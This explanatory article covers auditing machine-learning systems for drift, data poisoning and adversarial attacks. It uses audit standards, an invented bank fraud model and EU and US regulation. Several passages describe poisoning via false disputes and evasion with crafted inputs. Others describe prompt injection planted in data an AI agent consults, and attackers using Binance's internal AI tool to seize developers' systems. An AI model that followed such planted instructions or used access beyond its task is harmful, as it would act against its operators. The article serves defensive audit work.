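# Auditing Machine-Learning Systems for Model Drift, Data Poisoning and Adversarial Attacks

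## What does an auditor of a machine-learning system have to establish?

A machine-learning system is software built around a model, a function that turns an input into a score, a class, text or an action. Developers don't write the model's rules by hand but write a training procedure that fits its parameters (long lists of numbers) to data. Banks use such systems to check card payments for fraud, and many companies use them to answer customers' questions.

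A machine-learning system can fail even if its code is unchanged and nobody has broken into its computers. In model drift, the world comes to differ from the data the model was trained on, and accuracy falls. In data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts the training data. In an adversarial attack, someone gives the running model inputs designed to make it err. An auditor has to establish what the system consisted of during the audited period, and whether the owner's measures against these failures were adequately designed and worked in practice. Both tasks depend heavily on the records the owner kept while building and running the system.

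### How a system is built, and what stays on file

The white paper *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), written by German security officials, inspection bodies and researchers, divides the life of a system into planning, data, training, evaluation and operation. In practice, developers move back and forth between these phases and often have to return to the data once a system is in operation.

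Data collection comes first. The raw records may come from the organisation's own databases, a vendor's feed or the web. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes what a pipeline can save at this point besides the records: when it acquired them, from which source, and under which version of the schema, which defines what each field means. These details matter because a vendor may change how it cleans its data, or a field may change its meaning when a source system moves to new software, possibly without triggering any warning downstream. Unless the pipeline recorded the state of the source at the time, the change enters the dataset unnoticed.

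Most predictive models also need labels, the correct answers they learn from. Labels can be attached by people, software, or both. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes how investigators phone cardholders about suspicious payments, label each payment genuine or fraudulent, and return the labels to the system. A complete record of the labelling includes the labelled data, the instructions the labellers followed, and the rule for settling disagreements.

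Developers then clean the data and split it into three parts. The largest, the training set, goes to the training algorithm, which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss function, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Developers use a validation set to choose hyperparameters, the settings they must fix before training starts, such as the learning rate or the number of layers in a neural network. They hold out a test set until the end. Because the model has not learned from those cases, its error on them is a fair estimate of its error on new ones, provided the new ones resemble them. Deep neural networks often have more than 100 million parameters, and Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge that developers guide the training by intuition and experience, without a standard procedure.

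Two papers list the records that should be kept from a training run. *yProv4ML* (2025), which describes a record-keeping tool, sorts them into files (model versions, source code, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the parameters), settings, and measurements taken during training, such as the loss. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) has a longer list, which includes the criteria for including or excluding data, whether the data are real or synthetic, and the origin of any pretrained model the developers used.

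At release, the developers place the model inside other software together with a configuration, such as the score above which the bank will flag a payment. The system then performs inference, which means applying the fitted model to new inputs. Inference logs can hold each request, the output and any errors, and feedback records can add the true outcome once it is known. Staff monitor these records for signs of trouble and use them in the next round of training. The operator of a generative system also stores prompt templates and often a collection of documents that the system searches while composing an answer. The operator can update these documents without changing the model's parameters, so the system may later answer the same question differently.

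An auditor can read a system's code and configuration, which Cesarano and Monperrus call symbolic artifacts, but reading the parameters, which they call trained artifacts, doesn't show how the model will behave. The auditor therefore relies more on the surrounding records than the auditor of a spreadsheet would. Even a well-run system can lack what *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls auditability, which includes the availability, accessibility and traceability of the data, decisions and processes that an audit needs.

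Many machine-learning systems probably lack the logs an auditor needs. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 GitHub projects chosen because they showed some concern for privacy, fairness, security or similar principles. Even in these projects, developers commonly logged model performance but not the measures needed to check those principles. Public code is an imperfect guide to what a bank records.

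### What an audit is

An audit compares a system with a set of norms, called the audit criteria, which may come from law, a published standard or the organisation's own policy. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a definition in which the auditor systematically evaluates the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. An auditor who finds that a model catches 80% of fraud cannot say whether it passes unless the criteria specify how much it should catch.

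Much of an auditor's work concerns controls, the measures that prevent, detect or correct a failure. Financial auditing has the most settled vocabulary for testing them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States, wrote its standards for audits of financial reports, but the concepts also apply to machine-learning systems. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a control is effective in design if it would meet its objective when people with the right authority and competence operate it as prescribed. It is effective in operation if such people did operate it that way.

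Suppose a bank's policy forbids releasing a retrained model until an analyst who did not build it has checked its performance on held-out data against a fixed minimum. This control fails in design if the minimum is so low that any model would clear it, or if the "held-out" cases were also in the training set. It fails in operation if the model went live without the check because the analyst was on holiday. An auditor has to establish both that the check could catch an inadequate model and that it was carried out.

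The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires audit evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficient means there is enough of it, and the amount needed grows with the risk. Appropriate means it is relevant and reliable. More evidence does not make up for poor quality, so twelve monthly reports based on the same contaminated test set are no better evidence than one. When the company produced the information, the auditor must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that keep it so. For example, an extract from an inference log needs such testing because whoever ran the query may have left out a week of records without noticing.

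The PCAOB ranks the four usual ways of testing a control by how much evidence each ordinarily yields. Inquiry, such as asking the analyst whether she runs the test every month, yields the least and can never support a conclusion on its own. Observation yields more, but watching her run the test in October is evidence about October only, and people tend to be careful when an auditor is in the room. Inspecting the twelve monthly reports, including their dates and signatures, yields more still. In reperformance, which yields the most, the auditor repeats the measurement using the stored model and test set and compares the result with the figure in the report.

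Reperformance works better for a machine-learning model's tests than for its training. Scoring is mechanical, so a computer can score a whole month of payments again, and the PCAOB accepts examination of every item instead of a sample where software can do the work. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a second training run does not reproduce the same parameters bit for bit, so a mismatch does not prove that anything went wrong. A matching hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) ties the file to an earlier copy but does not show how that copy was made. The auditor can therefore use reperformance, the strongest kind of evidence, to check whether the model performs as reported on these data, but largely cannot use it to check whether the approved data and procedure produced the model, which is the question that matters for poisoning.

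A clean audit result gives reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty. Under the PCAOB's rules, a single lapse does not by itself make a control ineffective. Tests that cover a longer period provide more evidence than tests that cover a shorter one.

How much outsiders can rely on an audit also depends on who does it. Internal auditors belong to the organisation and report to its management or board. In external assurance, an independent auditor gives an opinion on which outsiders can rely. In certification, a certifying body attests that a system or an organisation meets a named standard. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reports that third-party audits are costly but earn more trust, especially when they lead to a recognised certificate. Diakopoulos considers independence central to an audit, and calls a product team's examination of its own model an "evaluation" instead. External auditors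 can still use some internal audit work. The PCAOB allows this to the extent that the internal auditors are competent and objective, and allows less of it as the risk rises.

Public auditors have begun to organize their checklists by stage of a system's life. The *AI auditing tool*, which Britain's National Audit Office produced with its counterparts in Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands, sets out expectations for data, development, evaluation before deployment, change control and live monitoring.

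### A bank's card-fraud model

Take an invented bank whose model scores 1,000,000 card payments a month. Of these, 1% are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. A month then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 17,900 | 982,100 | 1,000,000 |

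Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model catches, 8,000 / 10,000 = 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest payments that it flags, 9,900 / 990,000 = 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 8,000 / 17,900, or about 45%. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, more than half of the flagged payments are honest, because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1.

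Accuracy, the share of all payments that the model classifies correctly, is a poor criterion here because a model that never flagged anything would reach 99%, compared with 98.8% for this model.

Precision also depends on how common fraud is, which the bank does not control. If 0.1% of payments were fraudulent, the bank would catch 800 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms at the same recall and false-positive rate, a precision of about 7%. The example uses 1% to keep the arithmetic easy, and real rates are much lower. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) put fraud at around 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, though that figure covers all types of payment and is based on value instead of the number of transactions.

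The bank retrains the model every month on customers' disputes, which arrive up to 60 days after the payment, though the typical wait is shorter. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real system in which the bank had blocked about 30% of compromised cards within a day of the first fraud, and a large majority within a week to ten days. But Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that payment firms often wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Solozobov calls the interval between a decision and its true outcome the blind period.

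In the example, the bank knows on 31 March that the model flagged 17,900 payments that month, but not yet that it missed 2,000 frauds. Only payments made up to 30 January have labels that no further dispute can change, so an auditor working on 31 March can check recall approximately for January but not for March. The delay also affects retraining, because an undisputed payment from the middle of March may be honest or may be a fraud that the customer has not noticed yet. If the bank treats all such payments as honest, it trains the next model on some wrong labels, even if no attacker is involved.

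The bank's own decisions also make the model's performance harder to measure. As Deng (2026) observes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, operational decisions influence which outcomes anyone sees. When the bank blocks a payment, the customer has nothing to dispute, so nobody learns whether it was fraudulent unless an investigator asks. Deng proposes checking payments chosen at random, including ones that the model would have handled without human review. That removes the bias, but random checks find few frauds. Among the 982,100 payments let through, about one in 490 is fraudulent, so a random check of 1,000 would find two frauds on average. If recall had fallen to 70%, it would find three, and an auditor could not confidently tell those two results apart.

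Drift would occur if honest customers began shopping in a new way that the training data hardly contain, and false alarms rose above 9,900 a month even though nobody had touched the system. Someone could poison the training data by arranging for false disputes to reach the bank, so that the model learned from wrong labels at the next retraining. In an adversarial attack, a thief would work out what the model treats as safe and make a stolen card's payments match that pattern when the model scored them.

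## How do these risks differ from ordinary IT risks?

An auditor of ordinary software can test an automated check just once. If it works, it should keep working as long as nobody changes the program, because the program follows the same instructions every time it runs and does not depend on anyone remembering to do the check. This reasoning is sound for most business software, but drift, poisoning and adversarial attacks each undermine a different part of it.

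### Why one test is usually enough

In AS 2201, the PCAOB calls this shortcut benchmarking. Suppose the bank's payment software contains a simple rule, separate from the fraud model, that holds every payment above €5,000 until an employee approves it. In the first year the auditor tests one payment just below the limit and one just above it, and the rule works, which establishes the baseline. In later years the auditor may conclude, without repeating the test, that the rule still works if two conditions are met. First, the bank's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. Second, the auditor must verify that the rule has not changed since the baseline, which a reliable report of when each program was compiled (translated into the form that the computer runs) can help to show.

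Two test payments and a record of program changes can thus support a conclusion about millions of payments, but only if four things are true. The rule must treat all payments alike, so that two can stand for the rest. Its behaviour must depend only on the program and the data the program consults. Any change to either must pass through a channel the bank controls, such as its approval process for new code. Finally, the business conditions the rule was designed for must still hold.

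The PCAOB recognises that some of these assumptions can fail. It warns that an automated interest calculation may depend on the integrity of a table of rates. It also describes a control whose designer assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts. That control stops being effective once staff begin posting credits. Auditors must therefore establish a new baseline from time to time. The standard sets no interval, but the consultancy Protiviti (2022) reports that three years is generally considered appropriate. It also reports that high-risk areas such as revenue may not qualify for benchmarking.

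### Where the reasoning fails

A fraud model that the bank has bought from a vendor and cannot alter can still drift. An auditor could compare hashes and confirm that every file is identical to last year's, yet the same files may now produce many more false alarms. The model is therefore a weaker candidate for benchmarking than it first appears, even though the PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software when program changes are a remote possibility.

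As the example of the negative amounts shows, auditors already know failures of this kind. In that case, though, the designer's assumption fits in one sentence, and a programmer can have the software check it. A fraud model depends on the assumption that payments and fraud will be related next month much as they were in the training data. That assumption involves every input at once, and it can gradually become less true without any single event like the first negative amount. Testing it every three years therefore makes little sense.

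Poisoning can change a model harmfully without anyone bypassing a control. Access controls determine whether a person or program has permission to change something. Suppose a customer falsely disputes a payment. The customer has permission to file the dispute, the bank's software has permission to copy it into the training data, and a scheduled job has permission to retrain the model, so every entry in the access log is in order. An auditor can compare a table of interest rates with the rates that the bank's management approved, but there is no such list of correct answers for disputes, and investigators can phone only some of the customers.

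The PCAOB tells auditors to consider several factors before they use benchmarking, including how stable the application is from one period to the next. A bank that retrains its model every month puts twelve different models into service in a year, so a test of January's model is weak evidence about June's.

An adversarial attack exploits the assumption that a few test cases can represent the rest. If a company uses a model to screen job applications, an applicant who uploads a CV is a legitimate user, and the file is a valid document that passes the virus scanner. The applicant may still have worded the CV to make the model overrate it. With a generative system, the attacker does not need to be a user. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, describes how attackers can plant malicious instructions in outside data that an AI agent (a model that carries out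 tasks with the help of other software) consults. The paper distinguishes this from classical data poisoning because it happens at inference and does not alter the training data.

Held-out test cases resemble past payments, but attackers can choose payments that don't. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 fraudulent payments in a month, and the thieves behind half of them have found a pattern that the model catches only 10% of the time. The model then catches 4,000 of the other 5,000 frauds and 500 of theirs, so its recall falls from 80% to 45%, even though it still scores 80% on the stored test set.

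### Errors without a fault

If the €5,000 rule releases a payment of €6,000 without approval, the auditor has found a defect. But a model with 80% recall misses 2,000 frauds a month when it works as intended, so a single missed fraud doesn't show a defect. The auditor has to test the share of frauds the model catches, which varies by chance from sample to sample. In a random sample of 100 confirmed frauds, such a model will usually have caught between 76 and 84. It will have caught 72 or fewer in about one sample in thirty, so a result of 72 is a reason to investigate but 76 is not.

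Machine-learning failures also tend to be silent. Suppose a vendor starts supplying amounts in cents instead of euros. In an accounting system, somebody would probably notice that the totals no longer balanced. A fraud model would keep returning a score for every payment, and nobody could check the scores until they learned which payments were fraudulent, if they ever did.

Repairs differ as well. If the €5,000 rule contains a mistake, a programmer can correct the line and test it again. A model that misses one type of fraud has no such line to correct, because the parameters that produce the mistake also determine how the model treats other payments. Developers can retrain it with more examples of the missed type or put a fixed rule in front of it. Retraining may make the model worse at something else, so an auditor needs to check more than whether the reported failure is gone.

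The table sets the three risks beside a familiar one, an unauthorised change to a program.

| | Unauthorised program change | Drift | Data poisoning | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone alters code without approval | The world comes to differ from the training data | Someone corrupts the data the model learns from | Someone crafts an input to make the model err |
| Point of entry | Code store or live server | None: the inputs are genuine | Data feed, labels or a pretrained model | The normal input channel, or a document the model reads |
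| Visible sign | A changed hash with no matching approval | Shifting inputs or scores; lower accuracy once outcomes arrive | Often none, if errors are limited to cases the attacker chose | Often none, because each input looks valid |
| Conventional control that misses it | None, if change control works | Change control | Access control on an authorised feed | Login and file-format checks |
| Remedy | Restore the approved version and close the gap | Retrain on recent data, or adjust the threshold | Remove the bad data and retrain from a trusted copy | Limit attempts, add other checks, retrain |

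### What carries over

Most ordinary IT controls remain necessary. An attacker who can overwrite the live model's file doesn't need to poison its data, and an auditor who can't tell which model was running in June can't test that month's performance. The consequences of an attack are also familiar. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) sorts eleven types of attack on AI by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three categories security staff have long used to classify damage.

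The most detailed official attempt to adapt existing controls comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, with eleven controls as worked examples. Five of them already belong to the set that NIST recommends for any system of moderate impact. NIST does not propose changing the requirement itself for any of the eleven. It suggests new timing for vulnerability scanning and otherwise adds only guidance on applying the controls to a model.

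Least privilege (AC-06) is the rule that everyone gets only the access their work requires. NIST's guidance extends the rule to software and suggests that each training pipeline, inference service and monitoring agent have its own identity, with access only to specific datasets and model files. At the bank, the job that retrains the fraud model could then read the disputes but not replace the live model. An auditor can test this in the usual way, by inspecting the permissions and trying a forbidden action.

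Baseline configuration (CM-02) is the approved description of what a system consists of. NIST would add machine-learning libraries, model architectures, and the settings of the data pipeline and the model. Impact analysis (CM-04) means studying a change before making it. NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and it widens the analysis to cover effects on the data pipeline and the model's behaviour. For the bank, a vendor's new way of cleaning data would need the same review as new code.

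Automated monitoring (SI-04(02)) is harder to carry over from ordinary IT. The NIST guidance calls for automated methods that identify attempts at poisoning and evasion and alert the appropriate staff, but it does not specify how many attempts they should catch. An auditor could confirm that the tool ran all year and that staff answered its alerts, which would show that the control operated. The auditor could not determine from the logs or the guidance whether the tool's design allows it to recognise a poisoned dispute.

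Drift hardly appears in the outline because NIST built the overlay by matching controls to a list of attacks, and drift happens without an attacker. The worked examples mention it once, as a possible result of a configuration change. An organisation could follow all eleven examples and still miss drift caused by a change in its customers.

The outline is a discussion draft, so an auditor can use it for ideas but not yet as settled criteria. NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. In early December 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only the January outline. NIST renamed the project, formerly Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), on 20 October because an executive order of 29 September told federal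 agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It did not alter earlier documents, so the outline keeps its old name.

### How much of the risk is conventional?

Some researchers and practitioners doubt that attacks on models themselves deserve much of an auditor's time. The best-known statement of this view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues. Many laboratory attacks compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's output. The group, which included researchers from Meta and the security industry, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from such methods.

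Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the model was uncertain about about 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades and still worked.

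Their explanation is that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A real system also has more parts than its model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as having several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer has to get past every layer. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise argues that a weakness in a model does not always determine whether an attacker has penetrated the larger system.

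This evidence can miss the most successful attacks. The phishing study covered pages the model was uncertain about, but an attack that worked perfectly would make the model confidently wrong, so the page would never have reached the experts. Incident databases have a similar bias, since they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

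The old phishing tricks are conventional techniques, but they are still inputs crafted to make a model err, and neither access control nor change control would stop them. The study supports testing a model against simple, well-known tricks before elaborate mathematical ones, but it does not justify skipping model tests.

Newer data suggest the same but also have limits. In a survey of 602 companies, IBM (2026) found that more than 20% reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. Of the companies affected, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Joos (2026) adds that attackers got into about a fifth of these companies through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. The 92% figure does not show that the missing controls caused the breaches, since that would require knowing how many companies without such a breach also lacked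 them.

In the same survey, two AI-specific attacks were the most expensive of the incidents involving a company's own AI models or applications. IBM puts the average loss at $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs sensitive training data from a model, and at $5.89 million for prompt injection. Even if these attacks are less common, an auditor who weighs likelihood against damage can't ignore them.

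The security problems developers report are also mostly ordinary software problems. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) analysed 753 posts about security from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The most frequent problems included incompatible software packages and unsafe deserialization, in which loading a saved file, such as a model, can run hidden code. These posts may underrepresent poisoning, though, because developers may not notice when a model has been successfully poisoned.

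On this evidence, an auditor should begin with the ordinary controls, because attackers often enter where these are weak and every other test depends on them. But the evidence doesn't justify checking only those controls. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that research on AI security is extensive while documented incidents are relatively few, but there would also be few documented incidents if many attacks went undetected. The economic argument may weaken too, since IBM reports that attacks in general are becoming faster and cheaper to launch. None of these studies covers drift, which can occur without an attacker.

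### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is a useful test of the conventional view, because an AI tool played a part in it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets that hold Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed several times with a fake company and downloaded a "coding test" that contained malware.

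On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, said the only new element in the Binance hack was the use of the victim's own AI tool. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes him as saying of the other steps, "None of it required a model." He listed a poisoned package manager (tampered software, not data poisoning), a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. Segal was not part of the investigation, but his list fits the published sequence of events, and ordinary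 IT audits already cover most of the steps he listed.

The harmful withdrawals also went through an authorised channel. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that the attackers had submitted them from inside one of its services and that it had found no evidence of leaked wallet keys. Attacks on ordinary IT systems can therefore use valid-looking requests too. But Binance could have allowed fewer people and programs to make such requests, whereas a company that invites job applications has to accept CVs from strangers.

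The published accounts do not explain how the attackers used the AI tool. They may have given it instructions from the engineer's computer, and it may have had more access than it needed. That would be a failure of least privilege, a principle NIST already extends to AI agents. Or they may have used prompt injection, planting text that caused the tool to act against its operator's intent. A permissions review could have limited the damage in either case, but it would not have shown whether the tool could be misled.

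## Which laws and standards set the criteria?

Audit criteria can come from laws, which bind the organisations they cover, or from standards, which are voluntary until a law, a contract or an organisation's own policy adopts them. As of December 2026, the European Union's main rules for high-risk AI do not yet apply, the standard meant to detail their security requirements is still a draft, and the American guidance for banks is not enforceable. Most of these documents specify what owners should do, but not how well the model must perform afterwards.

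### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) concern high-risk systems. Some of these systems are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems for uses listed in Annex III, for example in education, employment or law enforcement. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties.

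The hypothetical bank's fraud model is not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. It also covers models that screen job applications. The bank could still write the Act's requirements into its own policy, and its auditor could then use them as criteria.

The central provision is *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The article does not mention drift, but a model that loses accuracy after release would hardly meet the consistency requirement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity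 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the robustness requirement to research on how models perform when data is noisy or shifts.

They also point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". Suppose a screening model picks out 80% of the suitable applicants at release and 74% two years later. An auditor can measure the decline, but nothing in Article 15 determines whether it is a breach.

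Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops). A screening model can create such a loop because the employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. If the model wrongly rejects applicants with career breaks, the next training set will contain few of them and nothing that would correct the mistake.

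Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The word "unauthorised" fits some of these attacks badly, since a job applicant is allowed to upload a CV. But the list includes inputs designed to cause errors, so a provider could not easily argue that the rule excludes a CV written to mislead the model. The same reasoning should cover prompt injection, which the list does not mention.

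The Act therefore treats accidents as a robustness issue and attacks as a cybersecurity issue. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's older Cybersecurity Act puts both under cybersecurity, even though a certificate under that law can count as proof of compliance with Article 15. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, can be used in a similar way. Proof under either law counts only for the requirements it covers, so an auditor has to check whether those requirements address poisoning and crafted inputs.

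The duties to keep records are easier to audit. *Article 12*, on the same European Commission site, requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically over their lifetime. The deployer must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*. This minimum may be too short for an audit of accuracy. An employer may need a year to find out whether it hired well, and by then it may have deleted the logs of the model's recommendations. The full text of *Article 26*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which gives an auditor grounds to ask for longer. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

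Under *Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must themselves collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. They must write a plan for this monitoring and include it in the technical documentation. An auditor can check that the plan exists and that staff follow it. The Commission's guidance and template, due by 2 September 2027, should clarify what a good plan contains.

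None of these duties on high-risk systems applies in practice yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. It postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The legislators blamed delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

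Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not it does. An auditor therefore needs the date on which the provider first released that type of system and a history of its design changes. Retraining makes design changes harder to judge because it changes the parameters but may leave the design unchanged. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit parts of Article 15 where other safety law gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.

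Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 55 requires adversarial testing and "adequate" cybersecurity for models classed as posing systemic risk. A company that only uses such a model to answer customers' questions does not have these duties.

### European standards

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed technical standards for the Act's general requirements by 30 April 2025. Following these standards is voluntary, but once the Commission has accepted one as a harmonised standard, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

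The standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, went out to national standards bodies for comment only in May 2026. As a draft, it creates no presumption of conformity, and its text may still change. CEN and CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has a provider describe the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decide which risks matter. The provider then selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The chapter on measures covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws in turn, and a further part covers threats to generative models.

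The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves servers, networks and ordinary software to conventional standards. An auditor who used it alone would therefore miss most of the steps in the Binance theft. The draft also does not cover drift, because it supports only the paragraph of Article 15 on attacks.

CEN and CENELEC state that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures in the draft standard do not guarantee protection against every attack. A successful attack therefore does not prove that a provider departed from the standard. The draft also lets a provider use an alternative where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because methods change quickly, but auditors will often have to judge how good a justification is instead of checking that a measure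 is in place.

A second European standard, EN 304 223, is already final. The telecommunications standards body ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains 13 principles, arranged in five phases from secure design to the disposal of data and models. It applies to generative and other AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, and it divides responsibility among developers, system operators and data custodians, who control the data. It is not one of the standards the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

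Each principle consists of numbered provisions. Those with "shall" are requirements for anyone who claims to follow the standard, and those with "should" are recommendations. Many of the requirements are precise enough to test. For example, developers and operators must create, test and maintain an incident management plan, and must repeat evaluations on any released model they intend to use. An auditor can ask for the plan, the record of its last test and the evaluation results. The requirement that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is less precise, because it states no limit on the attacker's skill or effort. Threat models should include poisoning, and operators should analyse their logs for signs of drift, but both are only recommendations.

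ETSI covers conformance assessment for EN 304 223 in a companion specification, TS 104 216. An auditor who works from EN 304 223 alone has to devise the tests.

The two European standards also define some terms differently. In prEN 18282, a "control" is only a measure that limits the consequences of an attack, but auditors also use the word for measures that prevent or detect attacks. The draft's definition of data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves during inference, and ETSI counts poisoning as a type of adversarial attack. An auditor who reports that a company has "no controls against data poisoning" should therefore state which definitions the finding uses.

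### American banks and AI companies

For 15 years American banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the replacement as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance covers development and use, validation and monitoring, governance, and vendor products. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

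The guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. If the invented bank were American, its fraud scorer would count as a model, but the rule that holds payments above €5,000 would not. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a bank's customer-service assistant, because the agencies consider these technologies new and rapidly changing.

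Monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes are directly relevant to drift. The bulletin mentions neither poisoning nor adversarial attacks.

The agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". An auditor therefore cannot report a departure from it as a rule violation. But many banks wrote internal policies to follow the earlier guidance, and an internal auditor can still test whether staff follow those policies. If a bank responds to the new guidance by dropping its yearly validation of the fraud model, the auditor loses a criterion even though the risk has not changed. In April the agencies were planning to request information soon on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

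Outside banking, the White House has said that six American companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Certificates and audit guides

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to govern its AI. Independent bodies can certify organisations against it, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for those bodies. A certificate is evidence that the organisation follows a process for managing AI risks, not that a particular model resists poisoning. The organisation also decides which of its activities the certificate covers, so an auditor should check the scope before relying on the certificate.

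Other documents can help auditors decide what questions to ask and what evidence to collect. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a catalogue of AI controls with auditing guidelines. ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, offers an AI audit toolkit, and the Institute of Internal Auditors has an AI auditing framework. These documents do not bind the organisation under audit, so ignoring their advice is not in itself a failing unless the organisation has promised to follow it.

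### Should there be a pass mark?

The table shows how far an auditor could get with the wording of each document.

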